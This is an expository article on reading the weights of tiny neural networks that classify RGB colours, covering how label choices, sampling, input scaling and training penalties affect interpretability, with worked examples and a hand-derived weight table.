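# Reading the weights of a tiny colour classifier: how a small network divides RGB space

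## What a small colour classifier computes, and what reading its weights means

A colour classifier is a program that takes the red, green and blue values of a colour and returns a label such as "grey" or "orange". A very small neural network can do this with three inputs, a handful of units in the middle and one or more outputs. All the numbers in such a network fit on half a page, and a person can use them to work out which colours get which label and how the arithmetic produces that result. Researchers call explaining neural networks from their internal workings mechanistic interpretability. A small colour classifier can be explained completely, whereas most work in the field deals with networks that contain millions or billions of numbers and explains them only in part.

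### The colour cube

Screens mix colours from red, green and blue light. A computer usually stores the amount of each as a whole number from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits. Dividing by 255 puts each of these three channels on a scale from 0 to 1. With the channels R, G and B as coordinates, every colour is a point in the colour cube, whose sides have length 1. Black is at (0, 0, 0), where all three lights are off, and white is at (1, 1, 1). Red, green and blue are at the corners with one light fully on. The remaining three corners have two lights fully on: yellow (1, 1, 0), cyan (0, 1, 1) and magenta (1, 0, 1). Each corner is diagonally opposite its complement, so red is opposite cyan, green is opposite magenta and blue is opposite yellow.

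The diagonal from black to white is the grey axis, where R = G = B. A colour moves off this axis as its channels become unequal. Chroma, the largest channel minus the smallest, is a simple measure of this inequality. It is 0 for every grey, 1 for pure red and 0.2 for a dusty pink such as (0.8, 0.6, 0.6).

The same RGB values can look different on two screens, and equal steps through the RGB cube do not always look like equal changes in colour. Neither fact affects the network, because its only input is those three numbers.

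### From a colour to a label

A neuron in such a network is a short formula. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the products. A positive weight on red raises the total for colours with more red, and a negative weight lowers it. The neuron then adds a number called the bias, which is the same for every colour and shifts the point where the neuron starts to respond. Finally, it applies a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

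In an invented example, a neuron has weights of 2, −1 and −1 for red, green and blue, and a bias of −0.5. For the orange (1, 0.5, 0), the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0 = 1.5. Adding the bias gives 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the neuron is on. For the middle grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the weighted sum is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Adding the bias gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron is off.

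Units of this kind between the input and the output are called hidden neurons, and a row of them that all receive the same inputs forms a hidden layer. Despite the name, anyone who has the weights can compute the value of every hidden neuron for any colour.

Now send the orange through a whole network with three hidden neurons and one output. Its three channel values go to all three hidden neurons at once. Each neuron has its own weights and bias, so the same orange may produce a large value in one, a small value in another and zero in the last. These three values then go to the output, which never receives R, G and B directly. The output multiplies each value by a further weight, adds the products and adds a bias of its own. The result is the score. In symbols, with h for the hidden values and s for the score:

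h₁ = ReLU(w₁₁R + w₁₂G + w₁₃B + b₁), and likewise for h₂ and h₃

s = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + c

The last line has no ReLU, so the score can be negative. If the network has a single output, the label depends on the score's sign. For example, a positive score might mean "coloured" and a negative one "grey". A network with more labels has one output for each, and its answer is the label with the highest score. Many programs then convert the scores into probabilities, but the usual conversion keeps them in the same order, so the label stays the same.

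Without ReLU, the three hidden neurons would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of R, G and B. The decision boundary (the surface in the colour cube where the network's answer changes) would be a single flat plane. ReLU is nonlinear, so it lets the boundary bend. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives a two-dimensional example with simpler hidden neurons that output either 0 or 1. Three of these neurons, each with a straight boundary, divide the plane into regions, and their outputs form a binary code for the region a point lies in.

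The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. There is one weight for every connection and one bias for every neuron, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* illustrates. A network with 3 inputs, 3 hidden neurons and 1 output has 3 × 3 = 9 weights into the hidden layer, 3 hidden biases, 3 weights into the output and 1 output bias, for a total of 16 parameters. Training usually starts from random values, which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts by small amounts to reduce the errors on a set of examples. Nobody chooses the final values, so we can learn something by reading them.

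### Three questions about one network

Someone with a trained colour classifier can ask which label a particular colour gets. Running the network settles that.

Finding a rule that reproduces the labels is a separate task. For example, the network's answers might all match "coloured if chroma is above 0.2, otherwise grey". Such a rule relates inputs to outputs, so a person can find and test it without examining the network's weights.

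Reverse-engineering aims to find the steps inside the network that produce the labels, including what each hidden neuron responds to and how the output combines the results. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, treats a network's parameters as the implementation of an algorithm. It divides the work of recovering that algorithm into taking the network apart, describing what the parts do, and testing whether the descriptions are right.

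Knowing the rule a network follows doesn't tell us what steps it takes, because different procedures can give the same results. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives sorting algorithms as the classic example, then turns to a calculation small enough to do by hand. The absolute value of a number x (its size without its sign) equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with one neuron for positive numbers and one for negative. Another two-neuron formula, 2 × ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1, gives exactly the same answers for any x between −1 and 1. At x = −0.5, the neurons in Olah's network have the values 0 and 0.5, those in the alternative have 0 and 1.5, and both networks return 0.5. Both compute the absolute value over this range, but only Olah's has a neuron that is on just for negative numbers.

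Olah worries that two mechanisms that give the same answers on familiar inputs may give different answers on unfamiliar ones. This is less of a concern for a colour classifier, because the set of possible colours is finite and a rule that holds for all of them can't fail on a new one. The steps the network takes still matter when someone changes it. A person who knows what each hidden neuron contributes can predict which labels will change if a neuron is turned off or a weight is increased, and the chroma rule doesn't help with that.

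We also can't safely guess a network's steps from how a person would do the task. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. People might do this by carrying digits, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

Reading the weights means turning the 16 numbers into a description of the network's steps that is precise enough for a test to prove it wrong. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare the task to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the machine instructions. The comparison is good because compiled instructions determine everything the program does and come without comments or variable names.

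### Why colour suits the exercise

Voss and colleagues were surprised by how seldom researchers look at weights directly, and they discuss three obstacles. A weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the two neurons it connects represent. Important effects may pass through several layers, so no single weight shows them. A large network also has too many weights to look at. A small colour classifier almost entirely avoids these obstacles because its inputs already have names, every path from input to output passes through just one hidden neuron, and it has only 16 parameters.

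A colour classifier also has only three inputs, the most that can be plotted in ordinary space. Its boundary is a surface inside a cube, which one can plot and rotate to see which colours lie on either side. The cat detector in Quanta Magazine's guide works on pictures of 50 by 50 pixels, so its boundary lies in a space of 2,500 dimensions.

An explanation of the network can also be checked on every possible input. With 256 values per channel, there are 256 × 256 × 256 = 16,777,216 8-bit colours. A network with 16 parameters needs 12 multiplications per colour, or about 200 million in total, which a laptop can do easily.

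Finally, the person running the exercise often knows the right answer. Whether a colour is exactly grey or has chroma above some threshold is a matter of definition, though people disagree about where a colour like "orange" stops. The forum post *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* makes the same case for tiny networks that compute logic gates such as XOR, where the experimenter also knows the correct function and can list every candidate explanation. If a method fails under those conditions, there is little reason to trust it on a large model.

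Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, chose colour as a testbed because the relations between colours are well defined and the structure inside the network is easy to display. Their networks are not classifiers but autoencoders, which compress a colour through a narrow middle layer and then try to reproduce it. Fraser and Wielopolski tried to delete red from a network by zeroing the weights into and out of one internal dimension. The mean squared error on red rose by 0.33, about what a random colour in its place would give, but the error on cyan also rose, by 0.34. Lime, purple, black, grey and white were unaffected. The effect on cyan has an obvious candidate explanation, because cyan is the corner opposite red, and the deleted dimension presumably had red at one end and cyan at the other. In a less familiar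 domain, the same kind of side effect might look like noise. When Fraser and Wielopolski trained a different design that kept other colours away from the red dimension, the same deletion removed only red.

### Earlier colour networks

Published readings of the weights of small RGB colour classifiers are hard to find, at least for trained networks with a hidden layer. The classifiers themselves are easy to find, but most of the existing work on them is teaching material or engineering that uses the network as a tool.

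The closest match is a paper by Grossu and Ciuluvica (2013), *Implementation of a "language driven" Backpropagation algorithm*. They tested a training method that pairs each example with a word, using the eight corners of the colour cube as a simple case. For each corner, their network has one output and a separate module of 12 hidden neurons, making 96 hidden neurons in all. Its four inputs are red, green, blue and the word, which is encoded as a whole number, with 0 for no word. A word shuts off the hidden neurons in every module except its own. The neurons use a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, instead of ReLU.

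For each corner, Grossu and Ciuluvica chose 29 colours around it, 232 in total. Pairing each colour with all eight words gives 232 × 8 = 1,856 training examples, one in eight of which has the right word. They then gave a trained network the eight corner colours with no word. It classified all eight correctly, with the right output between 0.87 and 0.94 and no wrong output above 0.13. They also report a success rate of 99.6%. This is the share of 300 training runs that reached a small enough error on every training example, not the share of colours in the cube that get the right label.

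The published labels cover eight of nearly 16.8 million colours. Grossu and Ciuluvica did not report the weights, the boundaries between the eight classes or the values of the hidden neurons. Their paper therefore does not show how the network classifies a middle grey, which is equally far from all eight corners, or an orange halfway between red and yellow. It also does not show whether the 12 neurons in a module compute different things or largely duplicate one another. These questions were outside the paper's purpose, which was to test the training method.

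The 3-3-1 shape, with three inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, has had practical uses. In *Online Tracking of Skin Colour Regions Against a Complex Background*, Basu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2014) trained such a network on 50 sample colours to find skin in video from a motorised camera. They did not publish its weights, but their table of sample colours shows how someone could misread them. The first row is a strong blue, with red 35, green 126 and blue 183, and in all eight rows blue is the largest channel and red the smallest. Swapping the red and blue columns gives tans and browns, so the headings are probably reversed. A network can learn the task equally well with the columns in either order, but someone who used those headings to interpret its weights would wrongly conclude that skin is blue.

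A hardware tutorial, VHDPlus' *Simple Neural Net*, uses a network of the same shape to pick out an orange (the fruit) in a camera image, and the user copies the weights into a chip without interpreting them. Elektor Magazine's *Understanding the Neurons in Neural Networks (Part 3)* uses a larger network, with six hidden neurons and four outputs, to recognise the lamps of a printed traffic light. That network also classified the light's surround, its frame and the background as "green". Training the spare fourth output to recognise three of the unwanted colours as "other" helped noticeably, but the article doesn't map how far the "green" region extended before or after.

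Some related work also interprets network weights. *Single and Multiple Illuminant Estimation Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) treats each of 240 units in a larger network, which estimates the colour of the lighting in a photograph, as a direction in the colour cube. Because each unit is a linear projection, the colour that produces its strongest response is always at a corner of the cube. The colour namer in *Keeping it simple* (2020) is closer to the present case, with three inputs modelled on the cone cells of the eye, three colour words and no hidden layer. After 100,000 learning trials, the word "blue" had positive weights of almost equal size from the blue and green cones and a strongly negative weight from the red cones. *Color Perception Network*, a class exercise from Tübingen, uses RGB inputs and three hidden neurons. It has students print the weights and leaves the interpretation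 to them.

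## Choosing the colours, the labels and the network

The students in the Tübingen exercise print whatever weights their training produces. Whether a reader can interpret those weights depends largely on choices made before training: what the labels mean, which colours the network is trained on, how large it is and what the training penalises. The labels matter most because they determine the shapes that the network has to reproduce.

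### Labels from a formula

The easiest labels to work with come from hue, saturation and value, the three sliders of many colour pickers. Smith (1978), in *Color Gamut Transform Pairs*, derived all three from the colour cube for use in painting programs. Value is the largest channel. Saturation is chroma divided by value. Hue is the position around the grey axis, starting with red at 0° and passing yellow at 60°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Seen along the grey axis, the cube has a hexagonal outline, and Smith measured hue along the sides of that hexagon instead of around a circle. This keeps the formula free of trigonometry. For colours between red and yellow, where R ≥ G ≥ B, it is

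hue = 60° × (G − B) / (R − B)

A hue of 30° makes the fraction one half, so 2(G − B) = R − B, which rearranges to R − 2G + B = 0. That is the equation of a plane. Now take an "orange" class that runs from 15° to 45°. The fraction is one quarter at one end and three quarters at the other, which gives two more planes:

R − 4G + 3B = 0 (hue 15°)

3R − 4G + B = 0 (hue 45°)

For pure orange, (1, 0.5, 0), the left side of the first equation is −1 and that of the second is 1. A colour belongs to the class when the first is negative and the second is positive. These two conditions work in the whole cube without a separate check that R ≥ G ≥ B, because they overlap only for hues between 15° and 45°. The first holds from 15° to 195°, and the second from 225° through red to 45°.

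The coefficients in all three equations add up to zero, so any colour with equal channels is a solution. The planes therefore all contain the grey axis, and the orange class is a wedge with its sharp edge along that axis. Close to the edge, the label depends on tiny differences between the channels. The colour (0.51, 0.505, 0.5) looks grey, but its hue is 30°, so its label is orange.

On the grey axis, the formula divides zero by zero and hue is undefined, but software still has to return a value. Many programs return 0°, which would label all 256 greys as red. Smith mentions another practice, reusing the hue from the previous calculation. That suits a painting program, but in a training set it would give the same grey different labels depending on which colour came before it. It is safer to give greys their own class, or to leave them out and say so.

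Saturation, value and chroma also have flat boundaries. The table gives each boundary for colours with R ≥ G ≥ B; swapping the channels gives the rest.

| Rule | Boundary where R ≥ G ≥ B | Shape in the whole cube |
|---|---|---|
| Hue = 30° | R − 2G + B = 0 | A flat sheet with one edge on the grey axis |
| Saturation = 0.5 | R − 2B = 0 | A six-sided pyramid with its tip at black |
| Value = 0.5 | R = 0.5 | Three faces of a smaller cube that has a corner at black |
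| Chroma = 0.2 | R − B = 0.2 | A six-sided tube around the grey axis |

The pyramid and the tube show why "grey" needs a careful definition. The stored colour (8, 0, 0) is almost black and has a chroma of only 0.03, but its saturation is 1, the same as pure red's. A network trained to call unsaturated colours grey has to label it "coloured", which would look like an error to someone who expected a chroma rule.

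A ReLU neuron switches on at a flat surface, so the decision boundary of a network with one layer of such neurons consists of flat pieces. Classes with flat sides suit these networks because a few neurons can match them exactly. Small differences in the labelling code can still matter to anyone looking for particular weights. A trigonometric version of hue agrees with Smith's at every multiple of 30° but can differ by about 1° in between, so it would slightly tilt the 15° and 45° planes.

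### Light or dark text

Choosing black or white text for a coloured background looks like an equally simple task. Wieruch, in *Neural Networks in JavaScript with deeplearn.js*, uses it to teach programmers how to train a network, and chose it because a formula already supplies the right answers. The formula calculates luminance, the relative brightness of a colour from 0 for black to 1 for white. In W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition*, part of the accessibility rules for the web, it is

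L = 0.2126R′ + 0.7152G′ + 0.0722B′

R′, G′ and B′ are amounts of light, not the stored channel values R, G and B. Except at very low channel values, R′ = ((R + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, and the same formula gives G′ and B′ from G and B.

Wieruch's code picks black text when the background's luminance L is above 0.179. This threshold follows from the contrast ratio that jasonm23's *Notes on color contrast WCAG* reproduces from the same rules. The ratio is the lighter luminance plus 0.05, divided by the darker luminance plus 0.05. White text therefore has a contrast of 1.05 / (L + 0.05), and black text has (L + 0.05) / 0.05. The two are equal when (L + 0.05)² = 0.0525, so L is about 0.179. For greys, the switch from white to black text falls between the stored values 117 and 118.

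The power of 2.4 makes this boundary curved in ordinary RGB values. On the face of the cube where blue is zero, the boundary meets the red edge at about 0.93 and the green edge at about 0.54. A flat boundary would pass through the midpoint of these two points, the brown (0.46, 0.27, 0). That brown has a luminance of 0.08, less than half the threshold, so the actual boundary bulges well away from black.

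A ReLU network can only approximate the bulge with flat facets. Its weights then describe where training happened to put each facet, which corresponds to nothing in the luminance formula. Feeding the network R′, G′ and B′ instead would make the boundary a single plane, so the task would need no hidden neurons. With the same labels, the weights can therefore be easy or hard to read depending on how the inputs encode the colour.

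Even here the formula is a convention. Since April 2026, the main browsers have had a function that chooses between black and white text for a given background. MDN's *contrast-color() CSS function* warns that the function picks black text on the mid-blue (34, 119, 211), where small black text is not readable. The luminance of that blue is about 0.182, just over the threshold, and its contrast is 4.6 with black and 4.5 with white. In a notebook called *wip neural networks with brain js*, a person chooses the labels instead, by looking at each random colour with black and with white text and clicking on one. This may give more readable text, but it provides no exact boundary to compare with the network's.

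### Labels from people

Colour names raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In 2010 the webcomic xkcd ran a survey in which people typed names for colours on their screens, and it collected over five million names in 222,500 sessions. The comic's author, Randall Munroe, dropped people who gave too many names that few others used, and people who gave the same name to very different hues. The second filter mainly caught people who typed one thing over and over, such as the most prolific spammer, who used a single racial slur for 2,400 colours.

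The regions behind such names need not have flat boundaries. The colour (0.5, 0.25, 0) has a hue of 30°, in the middle of the orange wedge, but most English speakers would call it brown. People also disagree, so an RGB value near a boundary appears in the data under several names. According to xkcd, the answers also vary because screens differ and because the colours people have just seen influence their next answer.

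Later processing can add structure that the survey answers did not have. Munroe reduced the survey to a list of 954 names with one RGB value each, usually the point where the name was most frequent. According to his notes, distributed with a copy of the list in the music programming language ChucK, he moved three colours to corners of the cube, including black from (0, 1, 2) to (0, 0, 0). He also merged spellings and left out "skin" and its variants. If someone used the list to label every colour in the cube with the nearest name, the boundary between two neighbouring names would be the plane halfway between their points. A network trained on these labels could have clean, readable planes that come entirely from the nearest-name rule rather than from how people divide up colours.

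The choice of list matters too. Sabitkyzy, Shagyrov and Shamoi (2026), in *Toward a Universal Color Naming System*, gathered 19,555 named colours from 20 sources and found no accepted standard. Four websites show four different colours as "pastel pink". A re-release of the survey data, TidyTuesday's *The xkcd Color Survey Results* (2025), is convenient for a small classifier because it includes only answers that match the five top-ranked names. But the network then has to give one of those five labels to colours that most people would have called something else.

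*Color Classifier*, a hobby project, asked members of an online community to sort random colours into eight classes such as "orange-ish" and "brown-ish". People who submitted more had a better chance of winning a prize. The project's author removed five contestants for garbage entries, including the one who had submitted the most. None of the classes is for grey, black or white, so the network's boundaries near the grey axis partly reflect what people chose when no class fitted.

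For a first attempt at reading weights, labels from a formula with flat boundaries are better than human labels, because if the weights make no sense, the labels aren't the cause. Human labels are worth collecting when the question is about how people name colours. They need a record of how often people agree, since a network can't match answers that contradict each other.

### Which colours to show the network

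Once a rule can label any colour automatically, the remaining choice is which colours to label. The obvious method is to pick each channel at random from 0 to 255, as Wieruch does for 1,500 training colours. This spreads the examples evenly through the RGB cube. It also spreads them evenly across hues, because for any given largest and smallest channel, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between them. The orange class spans 30° of the 360° hue circle, so it receives one twelfth of the examples, or about 125 out of 1,500.

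The same method barely samples other parts of the cube. Only one colour in 1,000 has all three channels below 0.1, so Wieruch's set probably has one or two colours that dark. Exact greys are even rarer, at 256 out of 16.8 million, and colours close to grey are also uncommon. A network can therefore classify greys badly and still score well on random colours. In the bug report *Not enough "grey-ish" data (Colour Classifier)*, DelSquared observed that greys were very uncommon in another crowd-trained classifier's data and that the network handled them poorly. DelSquared proposed adding artificial greys, either exact or with a small random difference between the channels. The second kind is more useful because it also helps the network learn where grey ends.

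Picking hue, saturation and value at random overrepresents dark colours. One example in ten then has a value below 0.1, a hundred times as many as in the cube, because this method gives the small region around black as many examples as the much larger region of bright colours. Either mixture is acceptable for training, but accuracy measured on a mixture that favours one region should not be reported as accuracy over the whole cube. This applies to the saturated part of the xkcd data, where 1.5 million answers come from a separate survey that covered only the fully saturated faces of the cube, on which black is the only grey.

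Sample code for the JavaScript library ml5.js trains a network on only nine colours: red at 255, 254 and 253 with the other channels at zero, and the same for green and blue. A network can classify all nine correctly with almost any boundaries, because no example lies near one. Its label for yellow or middle grey therefore depends on the random starting weights and the training procedure. Reading the weights would still explain what that network does, but would reveal little about colour. Training the network twice from different starting weights and comparing the labels over the whole cube can expose this problem. If the two networks disagree over large regions, the examples don't determine the labels there.

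### Scaling the inputs

Dividing the channels by 255 does not change what a network can compute. The neuron from the previous section, with weights of 2, −1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, would behave identically on stored values from 0 to 255 if its weights were 2/255, −1/255 and −1/255. But the scale affects training, because each adjustment to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. With stored values, an adjustment to a weight can be 255 times as large as one to the bias, so plain gradient descent moves the biases very slowly. The printout is also harder to read when the weights are in thousandths and the biases are not.

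A common mistake is to scale the colours during training but not when using the network afterwards. The neuron above then receives (255, 128, 0) for orange and computes 510 − 128 − 0.5, so its bias hardly matters. It also switches on for the nearly black (3, 1, 0), when it should stay off. A network with this fault treats dark colours like bright ones of the same hue.

Some programs also subtract 0.5, so that each channel runs from −0.5 to 0.5. This can help training, but it changes the biases. The bias for the 0-to-1 scale is the trained bias minus half the sum of the neuron's weights. If the weights add up to zero, as in the hue planes, the two biases are the same.

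### How many neurons, and of what kind

Wieruch's network for choosing text colour has hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons and two outputs, for a total of 2,784 weights, not counting biases. That is reasonable for a lesson on training, but too many weights to read. The test set has only ten colours, so a network that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right on about a third of such tests.

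A single hidden layer with very few neurons can be enough. Two neurons reproduce the orange class exactly, as this network shows, whose weights come from algebra and not from training:

h₁ = ReLU(−R + 4G − 3B + 4)

h₂ = ReLU(−4R + 8G − 4B)

s = h₁ − h₂ − 4

For pure orange, the hidden values are 5 and 0 and the score is 1. Red gives 3 and 0, and yellow gives 7 and 4, so both score −1. The score is positive for every colour in the class, 0 for all greys and negative for every other colour.

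The network is tiny but hard to read, because neither neuron switches on at the 15° or 45° class boundary. The first neuron is on throughout the cube except at the magenta corner, where it just reaches zero. The second switches on at the 30° plane, in the middle of the class, where the label doesn't change. On one side of that plane the score equals −R + 4G − 3B, which tests for the 15° boundary, and on the other it equals 3R − 4G + B, which tests for the 45° boundary. With more neurons, training could have produced a separate neuron for each boundary.

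The network with the fewest neurons is not always the easiest to explain. Too many neurons also make a network hard to explain, because several may share one job or cancel each other out. A sensible procedure is to find the smallest size that matches the labels almost everywhere in several training runs, then train a few networks with one or two more neurons and see whether their weights are easier to describe.

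ReLU suits this work because each neuron is either on or off for a given colour, and the score is an ordinary linear formula within any region where no neuron switches. The sigmoid neurons in Grossu and Ciuluvica's network are never completely off, and they make the boundaries curve, so a description of that network can only be approximate.

The drawback of ReLU is that a neuron can end up off for every training colour. Training then stops adjusting it, because small changes to its weights don't affect the error. These dead neurons are easy to find in a colour classifier. A weighted sum over the RGB cube is largest at a corner, so a neuron that is off at all eight corners is off everywhere in the cube. An equivalent test is whether the bias plus the positive weights total zero or less.

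The output layer should not use ReLU. Wieruch's code applies ReLU there by default, so neither score can be negative. If both scores are zero, the program displays black text, and the result looks the same as a real decision for black.

### Penalties and repeated runs

Training can include a penalty for large weights. Without one, a network that already labels every example correctly can often lower its error further by scaling up its output weights, so the size of the weights mainly reflects how long the network was trained. Penalising the squares of the weights keeps them moderate, while penalising their absolute values tends to push some of them to exactly zero, which makes the network shorter to describe.

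Whether zeros help depends on the labels. A value boundary such as R = 0.5 involves only one channel, so a neuron for it can have zeros for the other two weights. The 15° hue plane needs all three weights, in the proportions 1, −4 and 3. If the penalty is strong enough to remove the smallest, the weights no longer add up to zero and the plane tilts away from the grey axis. Bright greys then get different labels from dark ones. The first thing to try is a weaker penalty.

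Another option is to penalise neurons for responding to the same inputs, in the hope that each will specialise. Alba and López-Rubio (2026), in *From Latent Space to Training Data*, tested this on very small networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and as many hidden units as training examples, from 3 to 100. The units were Gaussian, meaning that each responds most strongly at one input, its centre, and more weakly the further the input is from that centre. Alba and López-Rubio trained the networks with every combination of three penalties, on five datasets for each size and from two random starts, making 480 runs in total.

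The penalty on overlapping responses barely changed how well the networks fitted the data. The average error with it was between 0.98 and 1.09 times the error without it. But with this penalty alone and at least five examples, every centre ended up outside the range of the inputs. The penalty adds up the products of the units' responses to the training inputs, and a unit whose centre is far from all of those inputs responds to none of them, so it adds nothing to the penalty. A penalty that pulled centres towards the examples made it easier to recover the training data from the centres at every size, though the gain was only 1% to 13%.

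Two details weaken the result. First, about half the centres start below zero because of how Alba and López-Rubio choose the initial weights, and about half were still outside the range after training on 100 examples without the overlap penalty. Second, the target outputs were random numbers between 0 and 1. Always answering 0.5 would give an expected squared error of 0.083, while the networks trained on 100 examples averaged 0.087 without the penalty and 0.089 with it. Both groups had learned almost nothing, so the study doesn't show that a well-trained network would keep its accuracy while its units drifted away.

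Numerical results for Gaussian units on one-dimensional data don't carry over to ReLU neurons in the colour cube, but a penalty on two ReLU neurons being on together has the same loophole. It falls to zero if one of the neurons is off for every colour. Anyone who uses such a penalty should check the cube's eight corners for dead neurons before concluding that the remaining neurons have specialised.

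The random seed sets the starting weights, which can determine whether a run succeeds and which of several workable arrangements it finds. Networks this small are quick to retrain, and the 480 runs of Alba and López-Rubio take about a minute on one processor core. It is best to train a few dozen networks, record how many match the labels, and fix the rule for choosing one before looking at any weights. Without such a rule, it is easy to pick the run with the tidiest weights and present it as typical.

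## Reading a network with no hidden layer

The easiest network to read connects red, green and blue directly to the outputs. Each class has four numbers (three weights and a bias), and its score is one weighted sum. The Tübingen exercise starts with a network like this and later adds the three hidden neurons.

### The Tübingen exercise

*Neural Networks in R*, Günther's slides for the exercise, begins with a lesson on colour vision because the course uses neural networks as psychological models. The script generates 500 random colours, and students train the network on the first 250. Günther named the colours by intuition. For each colour, the network's target is 1 for the assigned name and 0 for every other name.

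Before training, students count how many colours have each name and comment on the training set. They might note that only about seven of 250 random colours have a chroma below 0.1. After training, students try the network on ten more random colours and eleven chosen ones: the corners of the colour cube, an orange (255, 120, 0), a brown (139, 69, 19) and a light grey (169, 169, 169). They then print the weights and answer the questions "What do we learn from our single-layer network?" and "Does it make sense?" Neither the slides nor the script includes answers or results.

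The exercise uses the R package *neuralnet*, which Günther and Fritsch (2010) describe (Frauke Günther, not Fritz Günther, who wrote the exercise). By default, the package minimises the squared differences between outputs and targets and applies no activation function to the outputs. Without a hidden layer, this is ordinary linear regression, done once for each colour name. It has a single best solution, so all the students should get nearly the same table. The hidden-layer version is less predictable. According to the script, its training sometimes stagnates and needs another run.

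*Color Perception Network* leaves the channels on their stored scale of 0 to 255 and rounds the weights in its printed table to five decimals. A weight that would be 0.25 for channels from 0 to 1 appears as 0.00098, with only two significant digits. This rounding can change the gap between two scores by up to 0.008, enough to change the label of a colour near a boundary. Multiplying the weights by 255 before rounding avoids this.

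### A weight table worked out by hand

A small version of the problem shows what such a table looks like. The only training colours are the eight corners of the cube, and each corner is its own class. The training rule is the same as for Günther's network, but the colours and labels are different.

First subtract ½ from every channel, so that each channel is either −½ or ½ at every corner. Over the eight corners, these centred channels average zero and are uncorrelated with one another, so least squares gives each weight separately:

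weight = sum of (centred channel × target) / sum of (centred channel)²

For any class, the target is 1 at one corner and 0 at the other seven, so the top of the fraction is ½ if that corner has the channel on and −½ if it has it off. The bottom is 8 × ¼ = 2. Every weight is therefore ¼ or −¼. The bias for the centred channels is the average target, 1/8, which gives

score = 1/8 + ¼ × [±(R − ½) ± (G − ½) ± (B − ½)]

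with a plus sign for each channel that is on at the class's corner. Multiplying out the brackets gives the weights for ordinary channels:

| Class | Bias | Weight on R | Weight on G | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | ½ | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ |
| Red | ¼ | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ |
| Green | ¼ | −¼ | ¼ | −¼ |
| Blue | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ | ¼ |
| Yellow | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | −¼ |
| Cyan | 0 | −¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Magenta | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | ¼ |
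| White | −¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

Each class scores ½ at its own corner, ¼ at the three neighbouring corners, 0 at the next three and −¼ at the opposite one. These scores are far from the targets of 1 and 0, but the right class still has the highest score at every corner. The eight scores for any colour add up to 1, as probabilities do, but some can be negative. Bishop and Bishop (2024) show in *Deep Learning* that least squares always produces this sum when each example has a target of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest.

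To find the boundary between two classes, set their scores equal. For yellow and red, this gives

yellow − red = (¼R + ¼G − ¼B) − (¼ + ¼R − ¼G − ¼B) = ½G − ¼

Yellow scores higher than red when G is above ½, whatever the values of R and B. The same rule applies to any two corners that differ in one channel. The network therefore rounds each channel to 0 or 1 and returns the name of the resulting corner. Its regions are eight equal boxes, each containing 128 × 128 × 128 = 2,097,152 of the 8-bit colours.

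Three of Günther's test colours in the table are not corners of the RGB cube. The network labels orange (255, 120, 0) red, with a score of 0.382 against 0.368 for yellow, and raising the green value by 8 would change the label to yellow. Brown (139, 69, 19) is also labelled red, at 0.300, with black next at 0.277. Light grey (169, 169, 169) is labelled white, at 0.247, and no other class scores above 0.166. The network has only eight colour names, and neither orange nor brown is among them, so those two labels are unsurprising and their narrow margins are more informative.

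The size of the weights depends on the training colours. If the network had learned from a very large number of random colours, labelled by the same eight boxes, least squares would give weights of 3/8 and −3/8, but the boundaries would not move.

### Only differences between classes matter

One way to read the table is one sign at a time. Yellow has a negative weight on blue, so more blue lowers the score for yellow. Introductory courses often teach this reading. *CS231n_Notes_1.2* (2017), a set of notes on image classification, suggests that a "ship" class would have many positive weights on blue, because of the water, and negative ones on red and green. The online guide ml4a treats each class's weights as a template. In its network for handwritten digits, the weights for 0 look like a blurry 0. The colour table also fits this description, since the signs in each row show which corner of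 RGB space the class belongs to.

But the signs of the weights can change without affecting the labels. Adding ¼ to every channel weight of every class raises all eight scores by the same amount, ¼(R + G + B), so each colour keeps its label. Yellow's weight on blue, however, changes from −¼ to 0. Someone who would have concluded from the old table that blue counts against yellow would now conclude that blue has no effect on yellow's score.

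The difference between two classes is the same in both tables. White minus yellow is ½B − ¼ before and after the change, so the choice between them depends only on blue and switches at B = ½. The reliable way to read a weight is therefore to compare it with the same channel's weight in a rival class. Bishop and Bishop write the boundary between any two classes in this form, setting the difference between their weights, applied to the inputs, plus the difference between their biases equal to zero.

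The training method determines whether the common part of the weights has any meaning. Least squares sets it to zero, because each channel's weights must add up to zero across the classes for the scores to add up to 1. Many classifiers instead train on probabilities, usually computed with softmax. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the error does not determine the common part. Under plain gradient descent with no penalty on the weights, the sum of the red weights across all classes keeps its random starting value. Subtracting each channel's average weight from that channel's weight in every class removes this leftover and makes tables from different runs comparable.

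Eight classes form 28 pairs, but only 12 of them, one for each edge of the cube, meet along a surface. Red and green, for example, do not. The red score minus the green score is ½(R − G), so the two tie on the plane R = G, but yellow or white beats both there when R and G are above ½, and black or blue beats both when they are below. Anyone who computes the boundary between two classes therefore has to check whether a third class scores higher there.

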